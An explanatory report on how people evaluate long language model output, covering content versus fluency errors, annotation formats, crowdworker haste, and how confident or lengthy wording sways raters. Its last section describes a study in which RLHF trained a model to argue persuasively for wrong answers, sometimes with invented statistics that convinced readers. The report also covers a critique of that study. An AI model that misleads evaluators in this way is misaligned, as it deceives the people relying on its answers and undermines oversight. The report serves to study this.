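# Human evaluation protocols for finding factual and content errors in long language model output

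## Fluency errors and content errors

In human evaluation of language model output, people read text that a model wrote and record, under fixed instructions, how good it is or what is wrong with it. Researchers use it to compare models, companies use it to decide whether a system is fit for its job, and both use it to test automatic scoring methods. Readers can find two broad kinds of error. A **fluency error** is a fault in the form of a text, such as bad grammar, a misspelling or awkward wording. A **content error** is a fault in the meaning, such as a false fact, a contradiction, an unsupported claim or a misleading omission. Current models write clean prose, so most of the errors in their output are content errors. A method that catches bad grammar well can fail badly at catching content errors.

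Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, made the same distinction between form and content when they classified the ways people evaluate generated text. They noted that a sentence can be grammatical and still be wrong or nonsensical. They also distinguished evaluations that require only the output from those that require the system's input or a reference outside both, such as a body of real-world knowledge.

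### A small example

Suppose that a model receives this notice from the invented town of Marsby, with the instruction to summarise it:

> Under-18s travelled free on Marsby's buses from March to August. They made 48,000 trips, up from 40,000 in the same months last year. Trips rose by 9,000 on the two routes to the new secondary school, which opened in March, and fell by 1,000 on the town's other eleven routes. The scheme cost £210,000. The council will decide in November whether to continue it.

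The model returns four sentences:

> (1) Marsby's free bus scheme for under-18s have cost £210,000 over six months. (2) Young people made 58,000 trips, up from 40,000 in the same months last year. (3) The scheme also reduced traffic outside the town's schools. (4) With ridership up since travel became free, the council will decide in November whether to continue.

The "have" in sentence 1 should be "has". That is a fluency error, and anyone who knows English can see it without opening the notice. The 58,000 in sentence 2 is a content error. The sentence reads well and the number is plausible; only a comparison with the notice turns up the real figure, 48,000. (The slip more than doubles the increase, from 8,000 trips to 18,000.)

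Sentence 3 takes more work to catch because the notice doesn't mention traffic. A reader has to check the whole source to confirm that, which is quick when it is six sentences long but slow when it is sixty pages. Sentence 4 is harder still, since each statement in it agrees with the notice. It misleads by omitting that the whole increase came on two routes to a newly opened school and that trips fell everywhere else, so free travel may have had little to do with the increase. A councillor who relied on the summary could vote to spend another £210,000 because of that sentence. A reader who sees only the summary will probably find just the harmless fault out of the four.

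The notice in this example is the **source**, the document or data that the model received and that its output should agree with. A **conditioned passage** is text that a model generates from supplied material, such as a summary of a document or an answer based on retrieved web pages. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines **faithfulness** as staying consistent with the source and follows earlier work in tying **factuality** to knowledge of the world. The figure of 58,000 is unfaithful and, if the notice is right, also false. The traffic claim is unfaithful, but we can't tell whether it is factual without a traffic count. If a clerk had typed 48,000 in the notice when the true figure was 46,000, a summary that repeated 48,000 would be faithful but false.

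Ji and colleagues also separate output that contradicts the source from output that the source can neither confirm nor refute. In one of their examples, the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021, which is a contradiction. In another, the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source does not mention. Much of the literature uses "hallucination" for both, but the narrower terms are safer because other writers use that word only for false statements about the world.

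Material that a summary adds to its source can also be true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a news article about the London mayoral race that never states the year of the election. One model added "2016", which was correct. The study judged support and truth in separate rounds. In one, three trained annotators marked the words in each summary that the article did not support. In the other, three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to decide whether the summaries with such words were true. More than 90% of the added material was wrong. For the models of 2020, an unsupported addition was therefore usually false, though this may not hold for later models.

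### How people record their judgments

An **annotator** is a person who judges or marks text in an evaluation. Annotators may be students, domain experts, professional translators or the researchers themselves. A **crowdworker** is an annotator hired through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, usually without special expertise. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk needed more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95% to qualify. They earned a flat fee of $1.25 for rating five passages and explaining each rating, which rewards working quickly.

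What annotators write down depends on the format of the evaluation. Five formats cover most of current practice.

| Format | What the annotator does | A possible record for the Marsby summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Likert rating** | Scores the whole text, or one quality of it, on a short fixed scale | Fluency 4 out of 5, accuracy 3 out of 5 |
| **Pairwise preference** | Reads two outputs for the same input and picks the better one | This summary beats the other model's |
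| **Category label** | Assigns the whole text to a class | "Contains unsupported content" |
| **Span annotation** | Marks the exact words that are wrong and labels the kind of error | "58,000": incorrect |
| **Claim-by-claim judgment** | Judges short statements from the output one at a time | "Young people made 58,000 trips": not supported |

A typical Likert question, from *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), is "How do you judge the fluency of this text?", with five possible answers starting at "incomprehensible". The question is quick to answer and the scores are easy to average. But a 3 for accuracy doesn't show which sentence lowered the score or whether the annotator opened the source. Pairwise preference has the same weakness, because a single choice combines everything the annotator liked or disliked. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues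 (2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations that looked specifically for hallucinations. Of these, 28 used category labels, 14 used Likert ratings, 12 used span annotation and 5 used pairwise comparison.

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) used span annotation, which is more demanding. Annotators marked every faulty stretch of text and labeled it as an incorrect fact, not checkable, misleading, or other. In the Marsby summary, "58,000" would be labeled an incorrect fact, the sentence about traffic not checkable, and "ridership up since travel became free" misleading. The researchers annotated the text themselves because they thought the task was too complex for crowdworkers.

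A **claim** is a short statement from the output that an annotator can judge supported or unsupported on its own. Sentence 2 of the summary contains two claims, that young people made 58,000 trips and that they made 40,000 in the same months last year. The notice supports only the second. FActScore breaks long outputs into small facts of this kind and verifies each one. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) lists it among the standard ways to measure hallucination. This format handles omissions poorly, because a fact that the model left out never becomes a claim to check.

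Whatever the format, people sometimes judge the same text differently. **Inter-annotator agreement** measures how closely their judgments match. The plain percentage of matching judgments can make agreement look better than it is when errors are rare. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026), models turned small sets of database facts into a few sentences of prose. Of 110 outputs from one model, the human annotation flagged 9 as unfaithful, and an AI judge (a language model instructed to grade text) flagged 6. They had only one flagged output in common. The human and the judge still agreed on 97 of the 110 outputs, or 88%, because neither flagged the other 96.

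That sounds like good agreement, but most of it is luck. Someone who flags 9 outputs at random and someone who flags 6 at random will agree on about 87% of them, simply because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, the chance-corrected agreement is (0.882 − 0.873) / (1 − 0.873), or about 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The calculation is the same for two people. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also works for larger groups of annotators.

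Annotators can agree without being accurate. Two annotators who never open the Marsby notice may both mark only "have" and so agree perfectly. **Annotator recall** is the share of the errors in a text that annotators find. Researchers can estimate it with **planted errors**, which they add to a text so that they know what there is to find.

### Why better models make the distinction matter more

Fluency errors have been scarce for some years. *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* (2023) already reported very few misspelled words and malformed sentences from most of the models it covered. By 2026, AI judges used by Priyanka and colleagues gave nearly every system such high marks for fluency that the scores differed more between judges than between systems, and the researchers drew no conclusion from them. Human evaluation has begun to change in response. *What Are We Measuring in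 NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found that fluency has become less common as a criterion in human evaluations of dialogue and summarisation, while summarisation researchers more often ask about factual truth and omissions.

Content errors have changed as well. Some of the summaries that Maynez and colleagues collected in 2020 contained invented politicians. One turned Zac Goldsmith, a candidate for mayor, into "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", which a reader with some knowledge of British politics could catch from memory. Priyanka and colleagues compared T5-large, an older model they had trained for the task, with the much newer Nemotron-3-Ultra on the same 110 inputs. In the human annotation, 14 outputs from the older model and 9 from the newer one had unfaithful content, a gap small enough to be chance. But the kinds of error were mostly different. Only the older model garbled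 names or contradicted its input. All nine of the newer model's failures were plausible additions, like the traffic claim in the Marsby summary.

Other papers report similar findings. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), on doctors' notes about patients, describes a shift from outright fabrication towards plausible content that nobody can verify. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), annotators corrected models' rewrites of citizens' contributions to public consultations. In 72% of the errors, the model had added analysis or a conclusion that was absent from the original, even though the instructions forbade additions. Clumsy or wrong formulation accounted for 13%. The additions look like good writing, but in effect they attribute opinions to citizens that they did not express.

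Length makes content errors harder to catch. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* pointed out in 2021 that as models improve, evaluators have to read longer passages that depend on more context, and that form is the easiest thing to judge without careful reading. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word report takes forty minutes to read, but an annotator who skips it can still score its summary in thirty seconds. More input may also mean more errors. By one AI judge's count, the share of T5-large's outputs with a faithfulness failure rose from 8% when the input held one or two facts to 26% when it held four or more. The rate rose much more slowly for models that the researchers had only prompted, not trained for the task. No input had more than seven facts, so it is unclear how far the trend extends to whole reports.

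### What people are for when AI judges do the grading

AI judges are cheap and fast, and in 2025 more research papers on text generation used them than used human evaluation, according to Yang and colleagues. Human judgment is still needed to test whether the AI judges are any good. Schmidtová and colleagues argue that an AI judge needs to be checked against human judgments again for each new dataset or task.

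The results of such checks vary greatly with the kind of error and the model. Of the two judges that Priyanka and colleagues tested, one caught every contradiction and garbled name in the human-annotated sample and the other caught most, but they flagged only one of the twelve outputs with plausible additions. Without the human labels, the newer model would have looked almost free of faults. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark errors in 225 machine-translated test items, labelling accuracy errors separately from fluency or style errors. They then compared the marks of four language models with the translators' marks using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an annotator finds more of the reference marks and adds fewer others. GPT-5.2 scored 0.55 and LLaMA-4 scored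 0.13.

Human annotations can be inconsistent about where errors are. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), separate rounds of human annotation of the same translations matched each other on error locations with an F1 of at most 0.51. AI annotators matched the human annotations at 0.39 to 0.44, so people were modestly better at predicting what other people would mark. Grading an AI judge against human labels also leaves out any error that both the person and the judge miss, so careless human checking can make the judge look better than it is. For this reason, Priyanka and colleagues treat their figures for how many errors the judges catch as upper bounds.

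## Why quick ratings by non-experts measure fluency

A crowdworker might score the Marsby summary from 1 to 5 for fluency, accuracy and overall quality without opening the notice. If the worker spots only the grammatical slip and gives 4, 4 and 4, the accuracy score shows just that the summary sounded reasonable, even though it looks like a finding about facts.

### Reading time and pay

Checking a summary against its source takes far longer than skimming the summary for slips. At 240 words a minute, a worker reads a 300-word summary in 75 seconds and its 5,000-word source in about 21 minutes. Reading both takes about 22 minutes, almost eighteen times as long as reading only the summary. Going back through the source to check each name and number takes more time still.

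Online marketplaces commonly pay workers a flat fee per item. A fee of $5.52 works out at $15 an hour for the 22-minute reading, but $265 an hour for a worker who reads only the summary. Raising the fee doesn't help, since any flat fee pays the second worker almost eighteen times as much per hour, and a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't show which worker gave it. Many people would also assume in good faith that a request to rate a summary only requires reading the summary.

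Raters who haven't checked the facts still have to score accuracy, and how smoothly the text reads may influence their scores. Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes something in **processing fluency**, which is distinct from the fluency errors found in a text. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out well or poorly against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. They were guessing about obscure facts with nothing to consult, which is roughly the position of a rater who skips the source. But the experiment used single short statements and varied only their legibility. The rating studies described below did not measure processing fluency, so its role in their results is a plausible guess.

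### Separate scales that move together

Giving accuracy its own scale may not keep fluency from affecting its score. For years, machine translation researchers used one five-point scale for fluency and another for adequacy, which is how much of a correct translation's meaning the system's version preserved. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) had more than 100 people judge the output of competing systems, and compared how the two scales ranked those systems. Across twelve combinations of language pair and type of text, the correlation between the rankings ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. The researchers concluded that people "have a hard time separating" the two qualities.

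The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A good translation system may write sentences that are both smoother and more accurate, and with only five to eight systems in each comparison, two rankings can easily agree by chance. The individual scores were also unreliable. Cohen's kappa between judges was 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy, and judges who saw the same translation twice gave it the same adequacy score only 57% of the time. They had no guidance on how to quantify meaning or how many grammatical mistakes should lower the score by a point, and they spent an average of 26 seconds per sentence. Most of them were interested volunteers or researchers with systems in the competition, so this difficulty is not limited to crowdworkers.

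Ratings of text generated from data show the same pattern. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) reports crowdworkers' scores for 2,460 short outputs that systems had written from lists of facts, such as a restaurant's name, area and price range. Scores for informativeness, naturalness and quality were all highly correlated. The highest correlation, 0.81, was between naturalness and quality, but the quality question asked only about grammar and fluency, so this correlation is between two measures of form and isn't evidence that form influenced judgments of content.

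To test for leakage, researchers need to change how they collect the ratings and see whether the scores change. A follow-up by Novikova's group, *RankME* (2018), did this with 300 outputs from three systems. This time the definition of overall quality covered adequacy as well as grammar and fluency. In one version of the task, workers saw the input facts and gave all three scores together. In the other, they gave each score in a separate task, and those who rated naturalness did not see the input. On ordinary six-point Likert scales, the correlations were:

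| Pair of ratings | Rated together | Rated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality and naturalness | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Overall quality and informativeness | 0.00 | 0.54 |

When workers rated everything together, their overall scores followed how natural the sentence sounded and had no relation to whether it conveyed the facts, even though the definition of quality mentioned both. When they rated each criterion separately, overall scores followed informativeness instead. The researchers suggest this may be partly because workers saw the input facts when rating both quality and informativeness. The effect also depended on the scale. Some workers scored each output relative to a reference sentence (twice as good, half as good) instead of on a six-point scale, and their overall scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with informativeness even when they rated everything together. Overall quality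 scores from two evaluations can therefore mean quite different things even if both define quality in the same words.

In *RankME*, crowdworkers agreed closely about informativeness when they rated everything together on the Likert scale. Their intra-class correlation (an agreement measure for numerical scores, where 1 is perfect) was 0.93 for informativeness, compared with 0.07 for naturalness. The input was a short list of facts, which a worker can compare with a sentence or two in seconds. The non-experts seem to have been able to judge content when it was quick to check.

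### What untrained raters pay attention to

Many raters look at form when nobody tells them what to look for. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* asked 780 crowdworkers to guess whether a person or a machine had written each of five passages. The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes of a little over 100 words. Half of the workers saw machine-written passages from GPT-2 (2019), and the other half saw passages from its successor, GPT-3 (2020). Workers guessed correctly 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, where chance is 50%. The GPT-3 group was about as confident as the GPT-2 group despite being less accurate, with about half of the answers in each group marked "definitely" human or machine.

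Each worker also explained each guess or said what would make the passage seem more human. The researchers labeled 150 of these comments from the GPT-3 group. Of the labels, 47% concerned form, 25% concerned content, and the rest concerned beliefs about what machines can write. Spelling, grammar or punctuation came up in 45 of the comments. Workers often drew opposite conclusions from the same clue, and some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author while others took them as a sign of a machine.

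This is only indirect evidence about error detection, because nobody asked the workers to find errors. A news article with a wrong date can look perfectly human, so a worker who spotted the date had no particular reason to change the guess. Most workers also had to say how they would make the passage more human-like, which invites remarks about style. The comments do show where attention goes when the instructions are vague, and a request to rate "overall quality" is vague in much the same way. (A short training exercise with worked examples moved the comments towards content, though it did little for accuracy.)

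Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, tried a similar guessing task with 60 articles of under 1,000 words and GPT-4o, a 2024 model much newer than GPT-2 and GPT-3. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing labelled about 57% of the machine-written articles as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human-written ones. Their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Five people who often used models for writing correctly identified 93% of the machine-written articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human-written ones.

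Nine people is a small sample, and the researchers recruited four of the five frequent users because their backgrounds resembled that of an early participant who had done very well. How the two groups made their guesses is more useful to an evaluator. The inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word or neutral tone. The frequent users knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", so the successful readers also relied heavily on wording. Someone can be excellent at recognising machine prose and still overlook the 58,000 trips in the Marsby summary.

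### Crowdworkers and English teachers

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) surveyed 45 papers in which researchers had used Mechanical Turk to evaluate stories, puns and other open-ended text. More than half used a five-point Likert scale. Most left out details that would help a reader judge the ratings, such as what qualifications the workers needed (not reported in 32 papers) and what they were paid (not reported in 35).

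The researchers then ran the standard design themselves. They took 200 story prompts from Reddit, along with stories people had written for them, and had GPT-2 write stories for the same prompts. They cut every story to at most 150 words. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability, at $0.20 a story. Workers needed an approval rate above 90% and at least 1,000 approved tasks, and had to be in an English-speaking country.

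The researchers gave the human-written stories to new groups of workers on three different weekdays to see how stable the ratings were. The table shows the average scores.

| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, human stories, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, human stories, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
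| Workers, GPT-2 stories | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, human stories shown beside GPT-2's | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories shown beside human ones | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

The day on which workers rated the human stories could change a paper's conclusion. An evaluator using the day 1 ratings would report that people stick to the prompt better than GPT-2, by 3.71 to 3.44, while one using the day 3 ratings would report a tie. Workers also disagreed with each other about individual stories. For the human stories, Krippendorff's alpha never rose above 0.27 on any quality, and on day 2 it was close to zero for all four.

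Many workers could not have read the stories properly. Mechanical Turk's own timings were unreliable because workers often accept several tasks at once and do them one by one while the timers for all of them run. The researchers instead measured the time between submissions. One worker who averaged 360 seconds per story by the platform's timing had a median of 13 seconds by this measure. Across the experiments, an average of 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds, and the share reached 72% in the worst experiment. At 240 words a minute, a 150-word story takes 37.5 seconds to read, which leaves almost no time for the prompt and the four ratings. Requiring a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks barely helped, since 35% of the ratings still came from workers with medians under 40 seconds. Researchers seldom reject work on Mechanical Turk, so nearly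 everyone there has a high approval rate.

In one experiment, workers were paid $0.35 to rate the human story and the GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side. GPT-2 now scored 2.70 for relevance against 3.49 for the human stories, and it also scored lower on coherence and likability. Karpinska and colleagues think that workers who see only weak stories rate them generously, and that seeing a good story alongside resets their standard. If so, haste was not the only problem, because some workers could recognise an irrelevant story but had nothing to compare it with.

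Showing texts side by side only partly solves the problem. Alpha remained at 0.20 or below, so the averages became informative but individual ratings stayed unreliable. The method also needs a good human text for every input, which a company summarising its own documents rarely has. Comparison works best for faults that readers can identify by contrasting the two texts. If two summaries of the Marsby notice give 58,000 and 48,000 trips, a reader can see that they differ but still needs the notice to know which is wrong.

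The English teachers needed no such help. Three of them rated all the human stories and, a week later, all the GPT-2 stories, without being told that a machine had written the second set. They scored grammar almost the same for both. For relevance, they gave the human stories 3.82 and GPT-2's 2.54, while the workers had given GPT-2's 3.44. Relevance is the closest of the four qualities to faithfulness, because a rater has to compare the story with another text, the prompt. The comparison was easy here because a prompt is only a sentence or so long and many of GPT-2's stories soon wandered off the subject. The teachers called relevance the easiest quality to judge in those stories. The workers' scores did not reflect this fault, though it was plain to anyone who read the prompt and the story with care. Current models seldom ramble like GPT-2, and a hurried reader is even less likely to notice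 their subtler faults.

The two groups also reacted differently to the weaker stories. The teachers slowed down, from an average of 70 seconds per story to 87, as they tried to work out what the author might have meant. The workers' average fell from 135 seconds to 92. (Pauses between batches can inflate the workers' averages, so their fall is more telling than their size.)

Practice, as well as expertise, could explain the contrast. The same three teachers rated all 400 stories and said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most workers rated only one or two. The teachers also disagreed with each other on some criteria. Their alpha for the GPT-2 stories was 0.54 for relevance, but only 0.17 for coherence and zero for grammar. When two of them reviewed 60 of their most disputed ratings, one or the other rejected their own earlier score in about 20% of cases, often because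 of a simple lapse. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories. The researchers had found these teachers through personal contacts, so they repeated the test with three certified teachers from the freelance site Upwork, who also rated the human stories higher on everything except grammar.

Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 with crowdworkers, $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $262.50 with the teachers from Upwork, or 24, 31 and 44 cents per rating. But if an evaluator has to discard 42% of the crowdworkers' ratings because they came from people who worked too fast, each remaining rating costs 41 cents, more than a rating from the first group of teachers and nearly as much as one from the second.

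### When the task is to check a summary

There is similar evidence for summaries, which, unlike made-up stories, contain facts to verify. Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, modelled their experiments on the Text Analysis Conference evaluation, in which experts had assessed competing summarisation systems. Their Mechanical Turk workers could not reproduce the experts' ranking.

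A more recent study, *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), asked crowdworkers explicitly about content. It had 124 Prolific workers compare hotel descriptions with short "highlights" that a language model had written from them, and mark any words that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description. All the workers were native English speakers with good approval rates. The researchers ran three pilot studies first, encouraged workers to use the search function, and raised pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour for anyone who passed two attention checks. Only 24% of the workers passed, even though one check was a highlight for a hotel in Dubai that promised views across the Hudson River.

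The workers' marks were unreliable in a way the story ratings could not have revealed. Experts at the hotel-search company trivago reviewed 60 of the marks and found no error in 32 of them. False alarms were more common with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked information as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the description. This is still a failure to read the source, but it makes the model look worse instead of better. The workers marked faults in 42% of the highlights. Because more than half of the reviewed marks were mistaken, the true figure may be far lower, although any errors the workers missed would raise it.

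## How style, confidence and length sway ratings of chat assistants

Most of the ratings described so far are of older systems, whose faults a careful reader could often see. Chat assistants, which developers train to follow instructions and hold a conversation, write much better prose. Evaluators also tend to ask a simpler question about them, namely which of two answers is better. Seeing two texts side by side helped Karpinska and colleagues' crowdworkers notice GPT-2's weak stories, but it may not help people catch false statements.

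In 2023, several groups said they had nearly matched ChatGPT by training small open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built similar models for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). About 70 Mechanical Turk workers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and judged about 70% of the imitation answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions about things covered in Wikipedia, the imitation models did no better than the models they were built from, and sometimes did worse.

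The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When asked how one machine learning method improves on another, the best of them gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was wrong throughout. A worker with no training in the subject would have had little chance of noticing. This is only indirect evidence that style swayed the ratings, because the researchers didn't count factual errors in the answers that the workers compared. The 70% also includes ties.

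### Wrong answers against short or clumsy ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this more directly by planting errors in answers. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors and some contained spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. They edited any answer that lacked the intended fault.

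On Mechanical Turk, 377 workers compared the answers in pairs and picked the better one or declared a tie. They had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which every player starts at the same level (here 1000), gains points by winning and loses them by losing. The gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a contest:

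expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 100 points gives about 0.64. The table shows five of the twelve versions.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
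| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

In the crowdworkers' ratings, several major factual errors lowered an answer's score by 66 points, while halving the length of a correct answer lowered it by 121. The experts also preferred longer answers, but in their ratings the errors lowered the score by 270 points and the shorter length by 133. By the rating formula, crowdworkers would prefer the long answer with several major errors to the short correct one 58% of the time, and experts would do so 31% of the time.

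The major errors were obvious. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Raters could reject this advice without a source document. The crowdworkers' ratings also lie close together, with only 170 points between the best and worst of the twelve versions, which suggests that many votes were nearly random. Answers with major errors scored ten points higher than those with grammar mistakes, but this gap is therefore better read as a tie than as a preference for false answers. The experts' ratings have a different weakness, since each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

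Wu and Aji then asked for separate votes on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 a noticeably better judge, especially of accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' judgments. Separating the criteria had worked well in *RankME*, where workers could compare each sentence with a short list of facts. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers had to look up the facts themselves, and asking about accuracy separately did not make them do so.

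### Confident wording and long explanations

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined what overall scores reflect and how tone affects the search for errors. In their first experiment, one group of Prolific workers marked whether each of 900 outputs, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, contained any of ten kinds of error. A different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked.

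Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, even though other crowdworkers had noticed them. The analysis could not include errors that everyone missed.

The researchers also included answers to the wrong prompt as an attention check. Workers rated these below the answers shown beside them more than 97% of the time, so they were reading. But they also marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A poor general impression of an answer seems to have affected how workers judged its facts. Workers could pass the attention check by noticing that an answer was irrelevant, which takes far less work than checking a date.

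In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to change the tone of the models' answers. One instruction was to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", and another was to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of outputs that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

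| Tone of the answer | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Ranking the styles by the crowdworkers' marks gives the opposite order from ranking them by the researchers' marks, with assertive answers as the most accurate instead of the least. The researchers noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The two groups' marks differed in the same way, but less strongly, on misrepresentations of the request, which crowdworkers marked in 2.6% of assertive answers and the researchers in 19.3%.

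The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate above £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, they had to read the prompt and both answers, check the facts and look for several other kinds of error.

The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own marks are not a perfect standard either. Their sample of 300 outputs also covered five styles, with only about 60 outputs for each, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. These problems are much less likely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% for the assertive answers.

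Length can also create unearned trust. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes experiments in which people judged how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. They overestimated its accuracy when they saw its default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedging can therefore help people judge an answer. But in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the cautious answers received the lowest overall scores, so ratings like these would have penalized a model for hedging.

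### Training on ratings from people who can't check

Developers also use human ratings to train models, so a model can learn to make the kinds of errors that raters tend to miss. In **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF), people score or compare a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores.

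Suppose raters compare two summaries of the Marsby notice without opening it. One credits free travel with the rise in trips. The other explains that the whole increase came on two routes to a new school, so the effect of free travel is unclear. Many raters might prefer the first because it is simpler and more decisive. If they make thousands of choices like this, the reward model learns to predict high scores for simple, decisive summaries, and training pushes the language model to produce more of them. This can happen without anyone wanting a misleading model, because raters who haven't read the notice can see how simple and decisive a summary is but can't tell whether it is accurate.

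*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes errors harder to catch. A model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word). Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. A passage of that length takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so they did not have time to read it in full.

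In one version of the experiment, the reward model was trained on votes from a public website where people compare chat assistants. After the language model was trained with it, the share of answers that readers approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the model's accuracy barely changed, from about 52% to about 50%, which is what guessing would give. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that readers approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model built for this task, this share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and readers' decisions were wrong 58.5% of the time.

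The readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, so they hadn't become lazier. The model had become more persuasive. Before training, its arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, or cited invented evidence that was irrelevant to the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the reader cited them as the reason for agreeing.

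It is less certain that ordinary training would produce such a model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model was given only the beginning of each passage during training. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could reward only how good an argument sounded.

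Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the training with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and rewards no longer rose while accuracy fell. With the newer model but shortened passages that were hidden from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the gain. They did not repeat the study with human readers, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

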